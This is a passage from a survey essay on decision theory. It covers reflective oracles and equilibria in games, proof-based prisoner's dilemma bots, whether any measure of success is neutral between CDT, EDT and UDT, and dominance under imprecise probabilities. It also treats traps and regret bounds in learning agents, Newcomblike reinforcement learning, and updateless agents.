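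*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) solves the problem for a class that includes every computable strategy. Its players can consult a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about the probable output of programs, including programs that consult the same oracle. The oracle avoids contradiction by answering some questions at random. For example, a program could ask whether it is more likely to output 0 or 1, and then output the opposite of the oracle's answer. The oracle gives each answer half the time, so the program is equally likely to output either.

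With this device, each player can hold beliefs about all the strategies in the class and still have a best response within the class. Wyeth and colleagues prove that Bayesian players with suitable priors converge towards a Nash equilibrium in a known repeated game. Players who don't know the game can also converge if they use Thompson sampling, in which they repeatedly draw an environment at random from their current beliefs and act for a while as if it were the true one.

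Earlier impossibility theorems do not apply because the new class violates conditions they rely on. One condition is that for every randomised strategy, the class contains a deterministic strategy whose acts the randomised one always has a reasonable chance of choosing. The oracle's random answers allow strategies with no such deterministic counterpart.

A computer can approximate some reflective oracles, but it can never determine how close its approximation is. Wyeth and colleagues see a bigger difficulty in assuming that all players use the same oracle, which they find hard to justify outside special cases such as members of a common culture. Different oracles can resolve the same circular question differently, so players who share one already have a kind of coordination. The result also doesn't determine which equilibrium the players reach. For example, permanent defection is a Nash equilibrium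 of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and players who expect it from each other can predict each other perfectly.

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, use reflective oracles to model agents that predict their own actions as well as the rest of the world. Such an agent can treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will choose, so it cooperates with a copy of itself in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, as an EDT agent does. The agents' prior favours worlds with short descriptions, and a world with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents. The agents therefore start out expecting others to be somewhat similar to them.

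Meulemans and colleagues prove that these agents converge to what they call subjective embedded equilibria, in which each agent's policy is approximately optimal under its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its actions correlate with those of others. These beliefs can be wrong about actions that nobody tries. For example, two similar agents might each believe that the other would defect no matter what. Both would then defect and never see anything that contradicted their beliefs.

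### Why no player is best

No procedure does at least as well as every other against every opponent, as Barasz and colleagues show. For any program X, let Y be the program that defects against X and cooperates with every other program. X gets at most 1 against Y, whereas a program that always defects gets 3.

There is still no best player if the contest is restricted to opponents that respond only to behaviour. This restriction excludes Y, which someone might call unfair because it reacts to X's code, like a predictor who punishes a particular decision theory. Barasz and colleagues prove that if two proof-based agents of their kind ever behave differently against another such agent, some third agent cooperates with the first and defects against the second. One example is TrollBot, which cooperates with an agent if it can prove that the agent would cooperate with a program that always defects.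 PrudentBot gets 1 against TrollBot, while the program that always cooperates gets 2.

An agent can do badly against an opponent that is too complicated for it. Barasz and colleagues describe a family of slower FairBots, each requiring more elaborate proofs than the one before. Any proof-based agent that defects against unconditional defectors fails to cooperate with the slower ones, even though both would benefit from cooperating.

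Equilibrium selection leads to the same conclusion, even with ordinary opponents. A commenter on Demski's essay points out that if a game has several Nash equilibria and players aim for different ones, the best strategy depends on the opponent, as in Chicken. A respondent accepts this but objects to starting from Nash equilibrium, which assumes the players already know which equilibrium they are in.

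Demski responds to the general argument by saying that procedures can have desirable properties even if none of them is best. PrudentBot, for example, cooperates with copies of itself and with FairBot, and no opponent can exploit it. These properties hold even if Y or TrollBot exists. Barasz and colleagues suggest that PrudentBot may be good enough against the agents one would expect to meet, since programs like TrollBot are unlikely to arise naturally. They have not found a way to make that expectation precise, and it could be wrong wherever people design programs specifically to punish others.

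## Whether any measure of success is neutral between theories

How a program ranks depends on which opponents it meets. In *The lack of performance metrics for CDT versus EDT, etc.*, Caspar Oesterheld argues that even in a single, fully described problem, the payoffs don't show which procedure does better. Suppose an agent takes both of Newcomb's boxes and leaves with $1,000. Whether it did well depends on what it would have received if it had taken only one, which nobody observes. CDT and EDT disagree about how to work that out, so anyone who measures their success has to side with one of them first.

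The average one-boxer gets $990,000, which is $989,000 more than this two-boxing agent got. But the agent's opaque box was empty, so the agent would have received nothing if it had taken only that box. Compared with that outcome, it is $1,000 ahead. Both calculations are correct, and each comparison supports the theory that recommends using it.

Oesterheld calls the search for a metric "decision theory-complete", after the computer science term for the hardest problems in a class. He suspects that settling on a metric is about as hard as settling on a decision theory, and that it is fairly easy to match plausible metrics with plausible theories. The next table matches three metrics with theories. Its fourth column refers to the letter in XOR blackmail, which reaches only people who would pay and have no termites, and people who would refuse and have termites.

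| How we compare results | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb, million in view | Termite letter | Theory with these verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents who observed the same thing, grouped by act | One box | Both boxes | Pay | EDT |
| One agent, changing its act and holding fixed whatever the act does not cause | Both boxes | Both boxes | Refuse | CDT |
| All agents, grouped by policy, whatever they observed | One box | One box | Refuse | UDT |

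Whether an experiment with the termite letter counts against EDT depends on whether the comparison includes people who got no letter, though some critics think the experiment would refute EDT. Suppose 1,000 homeowners take part and 500 have termites, which cost each of them $1 million. If all 1,000 would pay, the letter goes to the 500 without termites, who each pay $1,000, and the average loss is $500,500. If all 1,000 would refuse, the average loss is $500,000, so refusing is better by $500 on average. But an evidential theorist can reply that among people who received the letter, payers lost $1,000 each and refusers lost $1 million each. The experimenters would have both sets of figures and would still need to decide which comparison to use.

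### Which agents it is fair to compare

Gallow, in *Riches and Rationality*, presents the dispute as a conversation between Erica, who takes one box, and Chloe, who takes two. Erica thinks long-run wealth is evidence of rationality, provided the agent faces the same choice repeatedly and always chooses the same way. Chloe objects, as Lewis and Joyce did, that the people being compared had different opportunities. When Erica presses her to say which comparison would be fair, Chloe ends up repeating familiar formulations of CDT.

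Schwarz shares Chloe's objection. He imagines giving a dinner where guests with a record of endorsing CDT order from a five-star menu, while those who have endorsed EDT choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The first group eats better, but this is no evidence for CDT, because the two groups had different options. One-boxers can agree about the dinner but deny that it resembles Newcomb's problem, because the host rewards people for their opinions, whereas the predictor rewards anyone she expects to take one box. The analogy holds only if people with a full large box and people with an empty one face different choices. That is plausible when the boxes are transparent, but it is part of what one-boxers dispute when the large box is opaque.

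The same question arises in *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses* (Skalse, 2021), which gives a recipe for constructing, for any decision theory, a problem in which another theory outperforms it. One response is that the two theories did not face equivalent problems. Skalse describes an account of equivalence that would defeat the recipe but would also change how we compare theories in Newcomb's problem. For instance, if equivalent problems must have the same box contents, most one-boxers and most two-boxers do not face equivalent problems, and the difference in their average winnings no longer counts in favor of either side.

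Some philosophers have turned the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument against EDT. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, distinguishes doing well because of one's opportunities from doing well because of one's decisions, and presents a new problem in which the argument is supposed to be sound against EDT. Weatherson (2024), in *Why ain't evidentialists rich?*, describes a series of choices in which EDT predictably does worse than CDT, but thinks such cases show little. For almost any two theories, someone can find a case where one does better on average than the other. A tournament that included all these cases would need a rule for how often each one comes up, and that rule could determine the winner.

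Yudkowsky and Soares tried to make the measure neutral by counting only fair problems, in which the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour. Schwarz asks what "depends" means here. If it means evidential dependence, EDT will often outperform FDT. A causal theorist will say that Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the payoff also depends on the contents of a box that the agent cannot affect. Restricting the comparison to fair problems therefore cannot settle the dispute unless both sides first agree on what dependence means.

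### Avoiding a sure loss

A less ambitious standard is only that agents avoid dominated strategies, meaning strategies certain to turn out worse than some alternative. According to several classic arguments for maximising expected utility, anyone who does otherwise is disposed to follow such a strategy. Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024) reply in *Winning isn't enough* that these arguments establish only that an agent should behave *as if* it had some prior and some utility function, not which prior it should have or that it should use one to make decisions.

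The two rain bets from the discussion of maximin show why. One pays 3 if it rains and the other pays 3 if it stays dry, and the agent can decline either bet and receive 1 for certain.

| Bets taken | Total if it rains | Total if it stays dry | Chance of rain that would justify this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 3 | 3 | Between 1/3 and 2/3 |
| Rain bet only | 4 | 1 | At least 2/3 |
| Dry bet only | 1 | 4 | At most 1/3 |
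| Neither | 2 | 2 | None |

An expected-utility maximiser refuses the rain bet only if it assigns rain a probability of at most 1/3, and refuses the dry bet only if it assigns rain a probability of at least 2/3. No probability satisfies both conditions, so it never refuses both bets. Refusing both is also the only dominated strategy. It is dominated by taking both, which pays 3 whether or not it rains.

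An agent that avoids the last row meets the standard, whatever its reasons. It might take the rain bet after studying the forecast, or just because it likes the word "rain". A chance of rain of 2/3 or more would explain its choice, but it need not have considered any such number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most decision theorists hold a similarly modest view, allowing gaps in an agent's preferences as long as they could be filled in coherently.

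An agent can also lose money without being worse off by its own standards. A reader of *Decision Theory Anti-realism* imagines buying a luxury car for $10,000, swapping it for a motorcycle and then a sports car, paying $5 for each swap, and selling the sports car back for $9,995. The reader would lose $15 in total but would have had the use of three vehicles.

### Dynamic Strong Maximality

Clifton and DiGiovanni use agents with imprecise probabilities to show how much freedom remains. Suppose an agent thinks the chance of rain is somewhere between 20% and 80%. Under a rule called maximality, it should reject an option only if some alternative is better on every probability in that range. The rain bet has an expected value between 0.6 and 2.4, so the agent may take either the bet or the certain 1. The same is true of the dry bet. If the agent considers each choice separately, it may refuse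 both bets and incur the sure loss.

Dynamic Strong Maximality avoids this by testing whole plans. Taking both bets is worth 3 at every probability and refusing both is worth 2, so the rule excludes refusing both. Each of the other three plans is best at some probability in the range, so the rule permits all three, and the agent can use a further principle to choose among them. An agent that wants the best worst case takes both bets, because either bet alone could have an expected total as low as 1.6. An agent that thinks it wrong to profit from other people's ruined holidays takes only the dry bet, and neither agent suffers a sure loss.

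The rule has to constrain later choices as well. A commenter on the essay asked what happens if the agent works out its permissible plans afresh at every step, and the reply was that it would probably still be inconsistent. After refusing the rain bet, such an agent would see nothing wrong with refusing the dry bet too. To prevent this, it must also exclude plans that were dominated from its earlier point of view. Doing so never requires it to choose something it now considers worse, because its present beliefs do not rank the dry bet against the certain 1.

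The commenter also suspected that an agent like this effectively has a precise prior. If it might have to bet on any question, it can avoid dominated policies only by settling in advance on odds for every question, and the commenter argued that those odds must lie within its range of beliefs. The reply was that the odds are a mathematical summary of the agent's behaviour, and the agent need not regard them as reasonable beliefs. The two sides disagree about what beliefs are, and the requirement to avoid sure losses does not settle that disagreement.

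Other readers doubted that the essay's argument was needed, since they knew of nobody who thought avoiding dominated strategies was enough to determine what to do. Clifton and DiGiovanni answered that people often say they choose whichever approach "performs best" without noticing how much this leaves open. The objection is about how many people hold the view, so it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

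One reader instead questioned dominance itself. In transparent Newcomb, leaving the $1,000 behind looks dominated only if we take the full box as given when comparing payoffs. If the predictor is perfect and we compare policies, two-boxing is dominated because it is certain to bring less. Anyone who applies the standard must therefore first decide whether to compare acts or policies.

### Past success, intuitions and other principles

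Clifton and DiGiovanni also consider the view that "winning" means doing whatever has worked in the past. A good record is useful only if the causes of past success are still present. Trusting one's gut, for example, may work well for judging people but badly for picking shares. An agent therefore needs beliefs about those causes. If its only reason for trusting these beliefs is that its way of forming beliefs has worked before, it must ask again whether the causes of that success are still present. Newcomb's problem raises a similar difficulty. Everyone accepts that past one-boxers became rich, but an agent cannot tell from the record alone whether taking one box now is a way to become rich.

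Other people judge a theory by their intuitions about cases. Someone who is sure that paying in Evidential Blackmail is a mistake will count EDT's recommendation to pay against it. Clifton and DiGiovanni think it is odd for anyone who judges acts by their consequences to judge a decision rule by whether it recommends a particular act. This seems too strict, since they accept general principles because they find them compelling on reflection. A verdict about a case can be compelling in the same way, although finding it compelling doesn't measure the theory's success.

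Their principles are "non-pragmatic", meaning that people accept them for reasons other than good performance. Occam's razor, for example, gives more weight to hypotheses with fewer basic entities and simpler laws. The principle of indifference gives equal weight to possibilities when there is no reason to favour any of them. In the rain example, indifference sets the chance of rain at 1/2, and the agent takes both bets. An agent can also take its prior from Occam's razor and update it to fit the evidence, and success then means maximising expected utility under the resulting probabilities. Clifton and DiGiovanni prefer to suspend judgement when their principles do not settle a question, and they accept that this might leave them with no idea how to benefit the distant future.

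Principles of this kind could supply the prior that UDT needs to compare policies, but they don't resolve the disagreement between CDT and EDT. Two people could share a prior and all their evidence, agree that the predictor is 99% accurate, and still disagree about whether to take one box. They would need a principle about choice to settle this, such as that only an act's effects count in its favour. Causal theorists already accept that principle, and evidential theorists reject it.

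### The designer's question

A programmer who builds agents can try to avoid the dispute by asking which procedure would lead to the best results if she installed it. Installing a program is an ordinary act with ordinary effects, so a causal theorist has no objection to comparing procedures this way.

*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) makes the comparison for Newcomb's problem. It scores a decision theory d by E(U(d)), the average payoff if an intervention sets the agent's theory to d. Any theory that makes every agent take one box scores the same as EDT, and any theory that makes every agent take both scores the same as CDT. Let Δ be the amount by which installing EDT instead of CDT raises the chance that the predictor expects one-boxing. With the usual payoffs,

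E(U(EDT)) − E(U(CDT)) = Δ × $1,000,000 − $1,000

If the agent's theory completely determines the prediction, Δ is 1 and EDT does better by $999,000. If the theory has no effect on the prediction, perhaps because the predictor looked only at the agent's school records, Δ is 0 and CDT does better by $1,000. The two theories do equally well when Δ is 0.1%. A procedure that randomises might beat both. For example, if the predictor foresees only which act is more likely, an agent that takes only one box 51% of the time always finds the million and averages $1,000,490.

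So the programmer's question has a factual answer, and in many cases programmers who favour CDT and EDT will agree on it. But their agreement depends on nobody having predicted what the programmer would build. Suppose that last week a predictor put $1 million in the box if and only if the predictor expected the programmer to build a one-boxer. What the programmer builds today cannot change the contents. A programmer who follows CDT therefore builds a two-boxer to get the extra $1,000, while one who follows EDT builds a one-boxer and expects to get the million. The theories disagree here because the programmer is now in the same position as the agent in Newcomb's problem.

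*Splitting Decision Theories* considers a machine that would find problems where two theories disagree, check how well agents do in them, and give itself advice based on the results. A commenter replied that one of these steps seems to already require a decision theory.

Even when all programmers agree, they agree only about what to install. A two-boxer who separates good acts from good policies, as Herrmann does and as *pragmatic fdt and predictors as game theory* also proposes, can program a machine to take one box without conceding that one-boxing is rational. The programmer's question may well be more useful to people who build agents, but it does not help someone who learns of the predictor only after the box is filled, because she has no chance to install anything.

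### Whether there is a right answer

*Decision Theory Anti-realism* concludes that there is probably no fact about which decision theory is best. It lists eight meanings of "better" and says there are many more. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing would do better if a miracle overrode the agent's program at the moment of choice, because its act would no longer have to match the prediction. One-boxing does better if we observe which actual agents end up richer. We could also judge a theory by how well agents do when they reason by it, or when their acts merely agree with it, and the results can differ if a predictor punishes the reasoning itself. Other meanings depend on how someone programs the agent, or which theory the programmer believes. The essay compares the dispute to arguments about the best programming language. It holds that people can choose whichever criterion suits their purpose,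 and that no disagreement remains once they have made it precise.

The essay also questions whether a predictable agent has a choice. It imagines a "Floating Decision Theory", under which people who fall off the Empire State Building should float gently to the ground. The advice is useless because nobody can follow it, and the essay argues that an agent whose act is certain in advance is similarly unable to act otherwise. This comparison is weak. As one reader pointed out, a self-driving car decides what to do by running its code, even though an engineer who has read the code can predict the result. The car can brake if its code selects braking, but a falling person can't float, whatever they decide.

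Another reader compared decision theory to the study of materials before modern chemistry. People then had several ways of classifying substances, each useful for something, and might have concluded that none was best. Chemistry later proved far more accurate and useful than any of them, and recent work on UDT and reflective oracles gave this reader hope of similar progress. A third reader answered that the comparison works only if the aim is to make something useful, such as a successful agent. Many people who argue about decision theory instead want to know what it is rational for them to do.

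The lack of a neutral metric does not establish anti-realism. If Oesterheld is right, success cannot settle the dispute without an assumption that one side rejects, but there could still be a right answer, which would have to be supported in other ways. Clifton and DiGiovanni do not claim that any fact independent of our minds makes their principles correct. They compare the situation to ethics, where someone who doubts that there are moral facts can still think hard about which principles to accept.

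The advice to pick a criterion that suits one's purpose may be enough for a programmer who knows what the predictor will examine, but it does not settle the choice for a person facing Newcomb's boxes. That person already has a precise purpose, to leave with as much money as possible, and one-boxers and two-boxers disagree about which choice serves it.

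## Whether guarantees for repeated problems bear on a single decision

A person who meets Newcomb's predictor only once cannot try both choices and compare the results. Most guarantees for learning agents concern long series of choices, and it is not obvious that they help this person decide.

Kosoy thinks guarantees for repeated problems do bear on a single decision, because she holds that realistic agents have to learn everything they know. In Newcomb's problem, for instance, an agent might know that the predictor is reliable because it has met many predictors before, in which case it has also learned that the money is there when it takes one box. On this view, a one-off problem is well posed only if an agent could have learned its description, so a good theory of learning already covers every well-posed one-off problem.

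The argument works best for agents that learned from their own choices. But an agent could instead learn how accurate the predictor is by watching a thousand strangers choose. It would see one-boxers leave rich and two-boxers leave poor, and causal and evidential theorists already accept that record but interpret it differently. So even if every well-posed problem must be learnable, what the agent has learned may not settle what it should do.

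Kosoy leans towards counting a problem as fair only if it is learnable. She would then not blame a learner for failing Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes and a perfect predictor, which the infra-Bayesian method fails. One reader replied that learning agents should solve such problems despite the difficulty.

Clifton and DiGiovanni take nearly the opposite view. They find that guarantees that an agent's worst-case regret will shrink to zero don't help with the decisions they care about most, such as how to make a catastrophe from advanced AI less likely. Nobody directly observes the outcomes that matter in these decisions, and some mistakes leave no second chance.

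Demski points out that a repeated problem can also have a last round. Suppose a learner takes one box only because this persuades the predictor to fill the opaque box next time. In the last round it has no such reason, so it takes both boxes, and a predictor who foresees this leaves the opaque box empty. If the agent knows which round is last, the same reasoning applies to the round before, and to each earlier round in turn. An agent that predictably takes one box does better, but the prospect of future rounds doesn't explain why it should take one box.

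### Traps

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy 2019) gives a simple example of a mistake that no later trial can repair. In one environment, an agent receives 1 per round as long as it performs act A. If it ever performs act B, it receives 0 from then on, whatever it does. In another environment, the two acts are swapped. The agent does not know which environment it is in.

After its first act, the agent is either ruined or knows which act is safe. If it starts with A with probability p and there are T rounds, its expected regret is (1 − p)T when B is ruinous and pT when A is ruinous. The table gives the figures for 1,000 rounds.

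| Chance of starting with A | Regret if B is ruinous | Regret if A is ruinous |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 100 | 900 |
| 50% | 500 | 500 |

The two regrets always add up to T, so one of them is at least T/2, and no algorithm can have vanishing regret in both environments. The coin toss loses half of everything available, however many rounds there are. Kosoy calls a state a trap if reaching it forces regret to grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

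Researchers usually avoid the difficulty by assuming that there are no traps or by dividing time into episodes. Some restore the starting state after each episode. Others measure regret separately for each episode, taking the agent's earlier actions as given, which can understate the loss from falling into a trap. For example, if the 1,000 rounds are divided into 100 episodes of ten and the agent ruins itself at once, it loses 10 in the first episode. Even the best policy would get 0 from that state in every later episode, so the agent's total regret stays at 10, although it has missed out on 1,000. Kosoy adds that algorithms designed to have low regret in broad classes of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter because they keep exploring at random, which may be acceptable in a simulator but not in surgery.

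Her own solution lets the agent hand some decisions to an advisor. The advisor never enters a trap and always has at least a small chance of making the best choice. The agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and plans to follow the best policy for that hypothesis. Before each act, the agent checks whether, under every hypothesis it still takes seriously, the advisor would sometimes perform that act. If so, the act is safe and the agent performs it. Otherwise, the agent normally lets the advisor choose and learns from the result.

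For an agent that looks about N rounds ahead, regret grows as N^(3/4) and the number of requests for help as N^(1/4). Going from 10,000 rounds to 100 million multiplies regret by 1,000 and requests by only 10, so the average loss per round falls by a factor of 10. The advisor need not be skilled, and if every act is safe, one who chooses at random is good enough. But the agent relies on the advisor's knowledge of what is dangerous, which it could not have learned safely by trial and error.

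A commenter on *Musings on Exploration* argues that whether a choice involves a trap also depends on how the agent divides its uncertainty among hypotheses. Suppose act A leads to heaven with probability 70% and otherwise to hell, while act B leads to each with probability 50%. If this is the agent's only hypothesis, A is the best policy and has no regret. But the agent could express the same beliefs as a mixture of hypotheses that each specify exactly where A and B lead. Under some of these, A leads to hell and B to heaven, so an agent that chooses A suffers a loss it can never make up. If heaven is worth 1 and hell 0, A's expected utility is 0.2 higher than B's under either description.

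The commenter concludes that nobody can build an agent that deals with all traps, and that a realistic aim is an agent that is optimal by our present beliefs. This concedes a good deal to Clifton and DiGiovanni. The reason to choose A is its expected utility under the prior. Whether there is regret depends on how we describe that prior, and the description doesn't affect the choice.

### Unobserved outcomes and early losses

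An agent can fail to learn even when it can reverse every choice. Suppose a foundation funds one of two programmes each year, both meant to help people living two centuries from now. Only one programme helps, but the annual reports would be the same whichever one it is. If the foundation funds the first programme in a fraction f of T years, it wastes fT years of funding if only the second helps, and (1 − f)T if only the first does. These are the same totals as in the trap example, even though the foundation can switch programmes every year.

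Clifton and DiGiovanni conclude that relying on proxies, such as annual reports, requires further assumptions to connect them with the outcomes that matter. Supporters of learning theory can agree, since Demski's *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* lists sufficient feedback about utility among the assumptions that a learning theorem would probably need. The two sides disagree about how many important decisions satisfy this assumption.

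Convergence on its own also puts no limit on early losses. An agent that takes both of Newcomb's boxes a million times, then one box in every later round, converges to one-boxing. Bounded inductive rationality restricts only the long run, so it permits any behaviour in the first million rounds. Regret bounds are more informative because they apply to finite numbers of rounds, but they are nearly uninformative about a single round. With rewards between 0 and 1, a bound of √T over T rounds allows a loss of 1 in the first round, which is the most any act can lose.

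Kosoy meets part of this objection by measuring convergence by how well an agent does over its whole life as it becomes more patient, rather than by whether an agent with fixed patience eventually improves. Success in a million years is worth little to an agent that cares mostly about the next thousand. Under Kosoy's measure, early losses always count. If each round matters 99.9% as much as the one before, the first 100 rounds carry 9.5% of the total weight, so an agent that wastes them does much worse overall. At 99.99%, they carry 1%. The guarantee therefore applies only to agents patient enough to have time to learn, which Kosoy says are the agents that interest her, and not to someone who cares only about the choice in front of them.

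### Newcomblike decision processes

A learner with unlimited time and good feedback may still not find the best policy. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies problems in which the environment responds to the agent's policy as well as to its acts. One of its examples is a self-driving car whose engineers have it choose at random each day between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers don't know which style it is using and treat it the same either way, so careful driving might well come out ahead. But once many cars that always drive carefully are on the road, people learn that they are timid and cut them off. The engineers' trial measured the effect of driving carefully on a given day, when they needed to know the effect of always driving carefully.

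In a Markov decision process, the standard model of repeated choice, the next state and the reward depend on the current state and the agent's act. In a Newcomblike decision process, they can also depend directly on the probabilities with which the agent chooses its acts. Bell and colleagues study value-based learners in these processes. Such learners estimate the future reward from each act in each state and mostly take the act with the highest estimate, but sometimes try others.

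Their version of Newcomb's problem has one state and small payoffs. If the agent takes one box with probability p, the predictor fills the opaque box with probability p. One-boxing pays 10 if the box is full and 0 if it is empty, and two-boxing pays 15 or 5. One-boxing is then worth 10p on average and two-boxing 10p + 5, so the policy as a whole earns

p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p

| Chance of one-boxing | Value of one-boxing | Value of two-boxing | Average earnings |
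|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 90% | 9 | 14 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0% | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The best policy is to always take one box, but occasional trials of two-boxing lead the learner away from it. In every row of the table, two-boxing pays 5 more than one-boxing, while the learner's earnings fall by half over the course of the table.

Bell and colleagues prove that such learners can converge only to ratifiable policies. They assume that, in the long run, the agent nearly always takes an act with the highest estimated value and its estimates become accurate for any policy it settles on. If some other act were better given that policy, the agent's estimates would eventually reflect this, and it would move away from the policy. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is always to take both boxes. If the predictor instead foresees each act with some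 fixed accuracy, even when the agent randomises, the problem is an ordinary Markov decision process and the same learner takes one box.

A learner that stops exploring could keep taking one box, because it would never discover that two-boxing yields more. But stopping exploration does not always preserve the best policy. In another example from the paper, the agent performs the first of two acts with probability p. The first act yields 1 − 100(p − ½)² and the second yields −100(p − ½)². The policy's average reward is p − 100(p − ½)², which is highest at p = 0.505, where it is about 0.5. For every p, though, the first act yields 1 more than the second, so a learner with accurate estimates cannot stay at that policy. If it keeps exploring, it can converge only to always performing the first act, which yields −24.

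Some learners never converge. In Death in Damascus, Death predicts the agent's policy and goes to whichever of two cities he expects the agent to be in. Choosing each city with equal probability is the only ratifiable policy, and also the best one. An agent that takes the act with the highest estimated value, except for rare exploration, never chooses with equal probability, so it cannot converge. In simulations of a similar problem, learners whose choices respond more gradually to their estimates reliably found the best policy, as long as they reduced their randomness slowly enough.

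These results count against judging a policy by whether learning leads to it. The agent ends up with 5 instead of 10 because it assigns values to acts while the predictor responds to policies, not because it lacks data. According to Bell and colleagues, earlier work usually considered learners that assign values to policies, and found that they converge to the policy with the highest evidential expected utility. A designer choosing between these learners must first decide whether to compare acts or policies, the question that already divides the theories. A causal theorist could even welcome the fall from 10 to 5, since two-boxing was the better act at every stage.

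### Acts that an evidential agent rarely takes

EDT also has a problem with exploration. An EDT agent that underestimates an act's value has a reason to avoid the act. If it almost never performs the act, it gets little evidence with which to correct the estimate, so the mistake can last forever.

*Musings on Exploration* explains why these estimates are so fragile. To calculate the expected utility given an act, the agent takes its average utility, counting every case where it does something else as 0, and divides it by the probability of the act. An error of 0.001 in that average becomes an error of 0.1 if the probability is 1%, and an error of 10 if it is 0.01%. *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* warns that the results may be nonsense for acts the agent almost certainly won't perform.

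One remedy is to force the agent to try every act occasionally, but Demski rejects it. If there were a button that destroyed the world, an agent that had to explore would eventually press it.

Forced trials can also give the wrong answer. Suppose staying on one side of a bridge is worth 0.5 and crossing is worth 1, but a troll blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses as an experiment, making crossing worth 0. An agent that starts with a low estimate for crossing crosses only as an experiment, so its estimate never improves, while an agent that starts with a high estimate crosses safely every time. *Musings on Exploration* calls the troll unfair because it interferes with the kind of experiment that reveals what an act causes.

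Demski prefers an agent that explores only when it expects the value of the information to outweigh the reward it gives up. Suppose a familiar act yields 0.5 per round, and an unfamiliar one has a 30% chance of yielding 0.9 every round and otherwise yields 0.1. Trying the unfamiliar act once loses 0.16 on average. If 99 rounds remain after that, the agent has a 30% chance of gaining an extra 0.4 in each of them, an expected gain of about 11.9, so it should try the unfamiliar act. In a single decision, the agent can't use the information later, so it should take the 0.5.

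An agent that explores in this way still never tests an act it wrongly believes to be disastrous. With an unlucky prior, the idealised Bayesian agent AIXI may be so sure that departing from a certain series of acts leads to hell that it never does so. Demski hopes to prove that, in problems without predictors, essentially only a belief in traps would stop a suitable agent from exploring enough. However, *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) notes that agents who only exploit what they already know may still converge to the best option if the problem has a suitable structure.

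CDT has the same difficulty. Demski imagines a CDT agent in repeated Newcomb with $1 in the small box and $10 in the large one when it is full. The agent takes one box, finds $10 and concludes that it would have had $11 if it had taken both. It never sees the result of the choice it did not make, so it may keep this belief no matter how often it plays. An EDT agent can at least test its estimate for two-boxing by taking both boxes.

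### Weaker guarantees and testable claims

A supporter of learning guarantees can respond by asking less of the agent. In the trap example, no agent does well compared with someone who knows which act is safe. But we can combine the two environments into a single infra-Bayesian hypothesis that leaves open which one is real. The most any policy can then guarantee is T/2, by tossing a coin at the start. An agent that does this has no regret by the new standard, so the example no longer counts as a trap, although the agent's prospects are the same as before.

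Another response is to assume there are no traps. In a comment on *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Kosoy says that some condition of this kind is clearly enough for learnability. For example, if there are finitely many hypotheses and nothing carries over from one episode to the next, a simple algorithm can learn which hypothesis to act on by trying each one.

*Musings on Exploration* gives a reason to think that real traps are less of an obstacle than they seem. An agent that knows something about the world can usually find evidence of a danger without running into it. For example, smaller tests are enough to show that launching a nuclear arsenal would be a disaster. A commenter replies that some simple hypotheses predict well up to a critical moment and then go wrong, so no earlier evidence would warn the agent. The assumption that the agent can find evidence safely is therefore most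 doubtful for decisions unlike any it has made before.

If agents facing counterfactual mugging make visible commitments, as Kosoy proposes, they can also test the claim that the predictor rewards agents who would pay. Suppose an agent commits to paying for 100 rounds and then to refusing for 100 rounds. If the claim is true, the agent gains about $45,000 in the first series and nothing in the second. The commitments turn a claim about what would have happened into a prediction about what will happen under each commitment.

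This supports paying in a single mugging only if the agent has already learned about such predictors and has reason to think this one is similar. The experiment's 200 rounds also show how the predictor treats agents that have visibly committed themselves, but not whether she would reward an agent that would pay without having made a commitment.

Demski describes another way experience can help with a problem that occurs only once. Suppose an agent and a predictor have each other's source code and some time to think before they act. The agent could spend part of that time on smaller practice problems, treating each as if it were the only one. It might notice that it does better when it decides early, while a slower predictor can still follow its reasoning, and so decide early to take one box in the real encounter. Kosoy has sketched how an agent could learn a similar rule over repeated rounds,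 namely that the predictor cooperates if the agent both cooperates and avoids calculations too demanding for the predictor to reproduce. In Demski's version, the agent repeats only the practice problems and makes the real decision once. It must still judge whether the real predictor resembles the ones it practised on, and good practice results alone cannot settle that.

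## How far an agent should refuse to act on what it has learned

An agent that decides early gives up the use of what it would have learned later. This can be worthwhile if someone is trying to predict how it will respond. In 2024 the researcher Martín Soto described the choice as a trade-off between learning and strategic advantage. An agent that lets its action depend on a piece of information can choose well whatever that information turns out to be, but anyone who knows about the dependence can exploit it.

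In Chicken, for example, a driver might watch the other car, go straight if it swerves and swerve if it goes straight. This driver never crashes, but an opponent who knows the plan will go straight and get 3, leaving the driver with 0. If the opponent knew instead that the driver would go straight whatever happened, the opponent would swerve and the driver would get 3. But a driver who always goes straight would crash into an opponent who also went straight because they hadn't noticed this policy or didn't care about it.

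### Learning something and acting on it

Soto sometimes described updateless agents as scared of information. Yudkowsky objected that such an agent never needs to avoid learning anything, because it can know a fact without acting on it. It responds to what it learns as its earlier self would have wanted, so learning something cannot make it act against its plan. The only exception he allowed was an opponent who punishes the agent simply for having learned something, and he thought the opponent would lose by doing so.

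Soto accepted the correction but said that the trade-off remains. The agent still has to use its prior to decide which acts will depend on which facts. An agent that starts out expecting exploitative opponents will ignore facts that a more trusting agent would use, and Soto knows of no rule that gives the right answer for every prior. The agent can't avoid this by learning everything first and then deciding what to use, because if that decision depends on what it has learned, others can exploit the dependence, and if it doesn't, the agent is still deciding by its prior.

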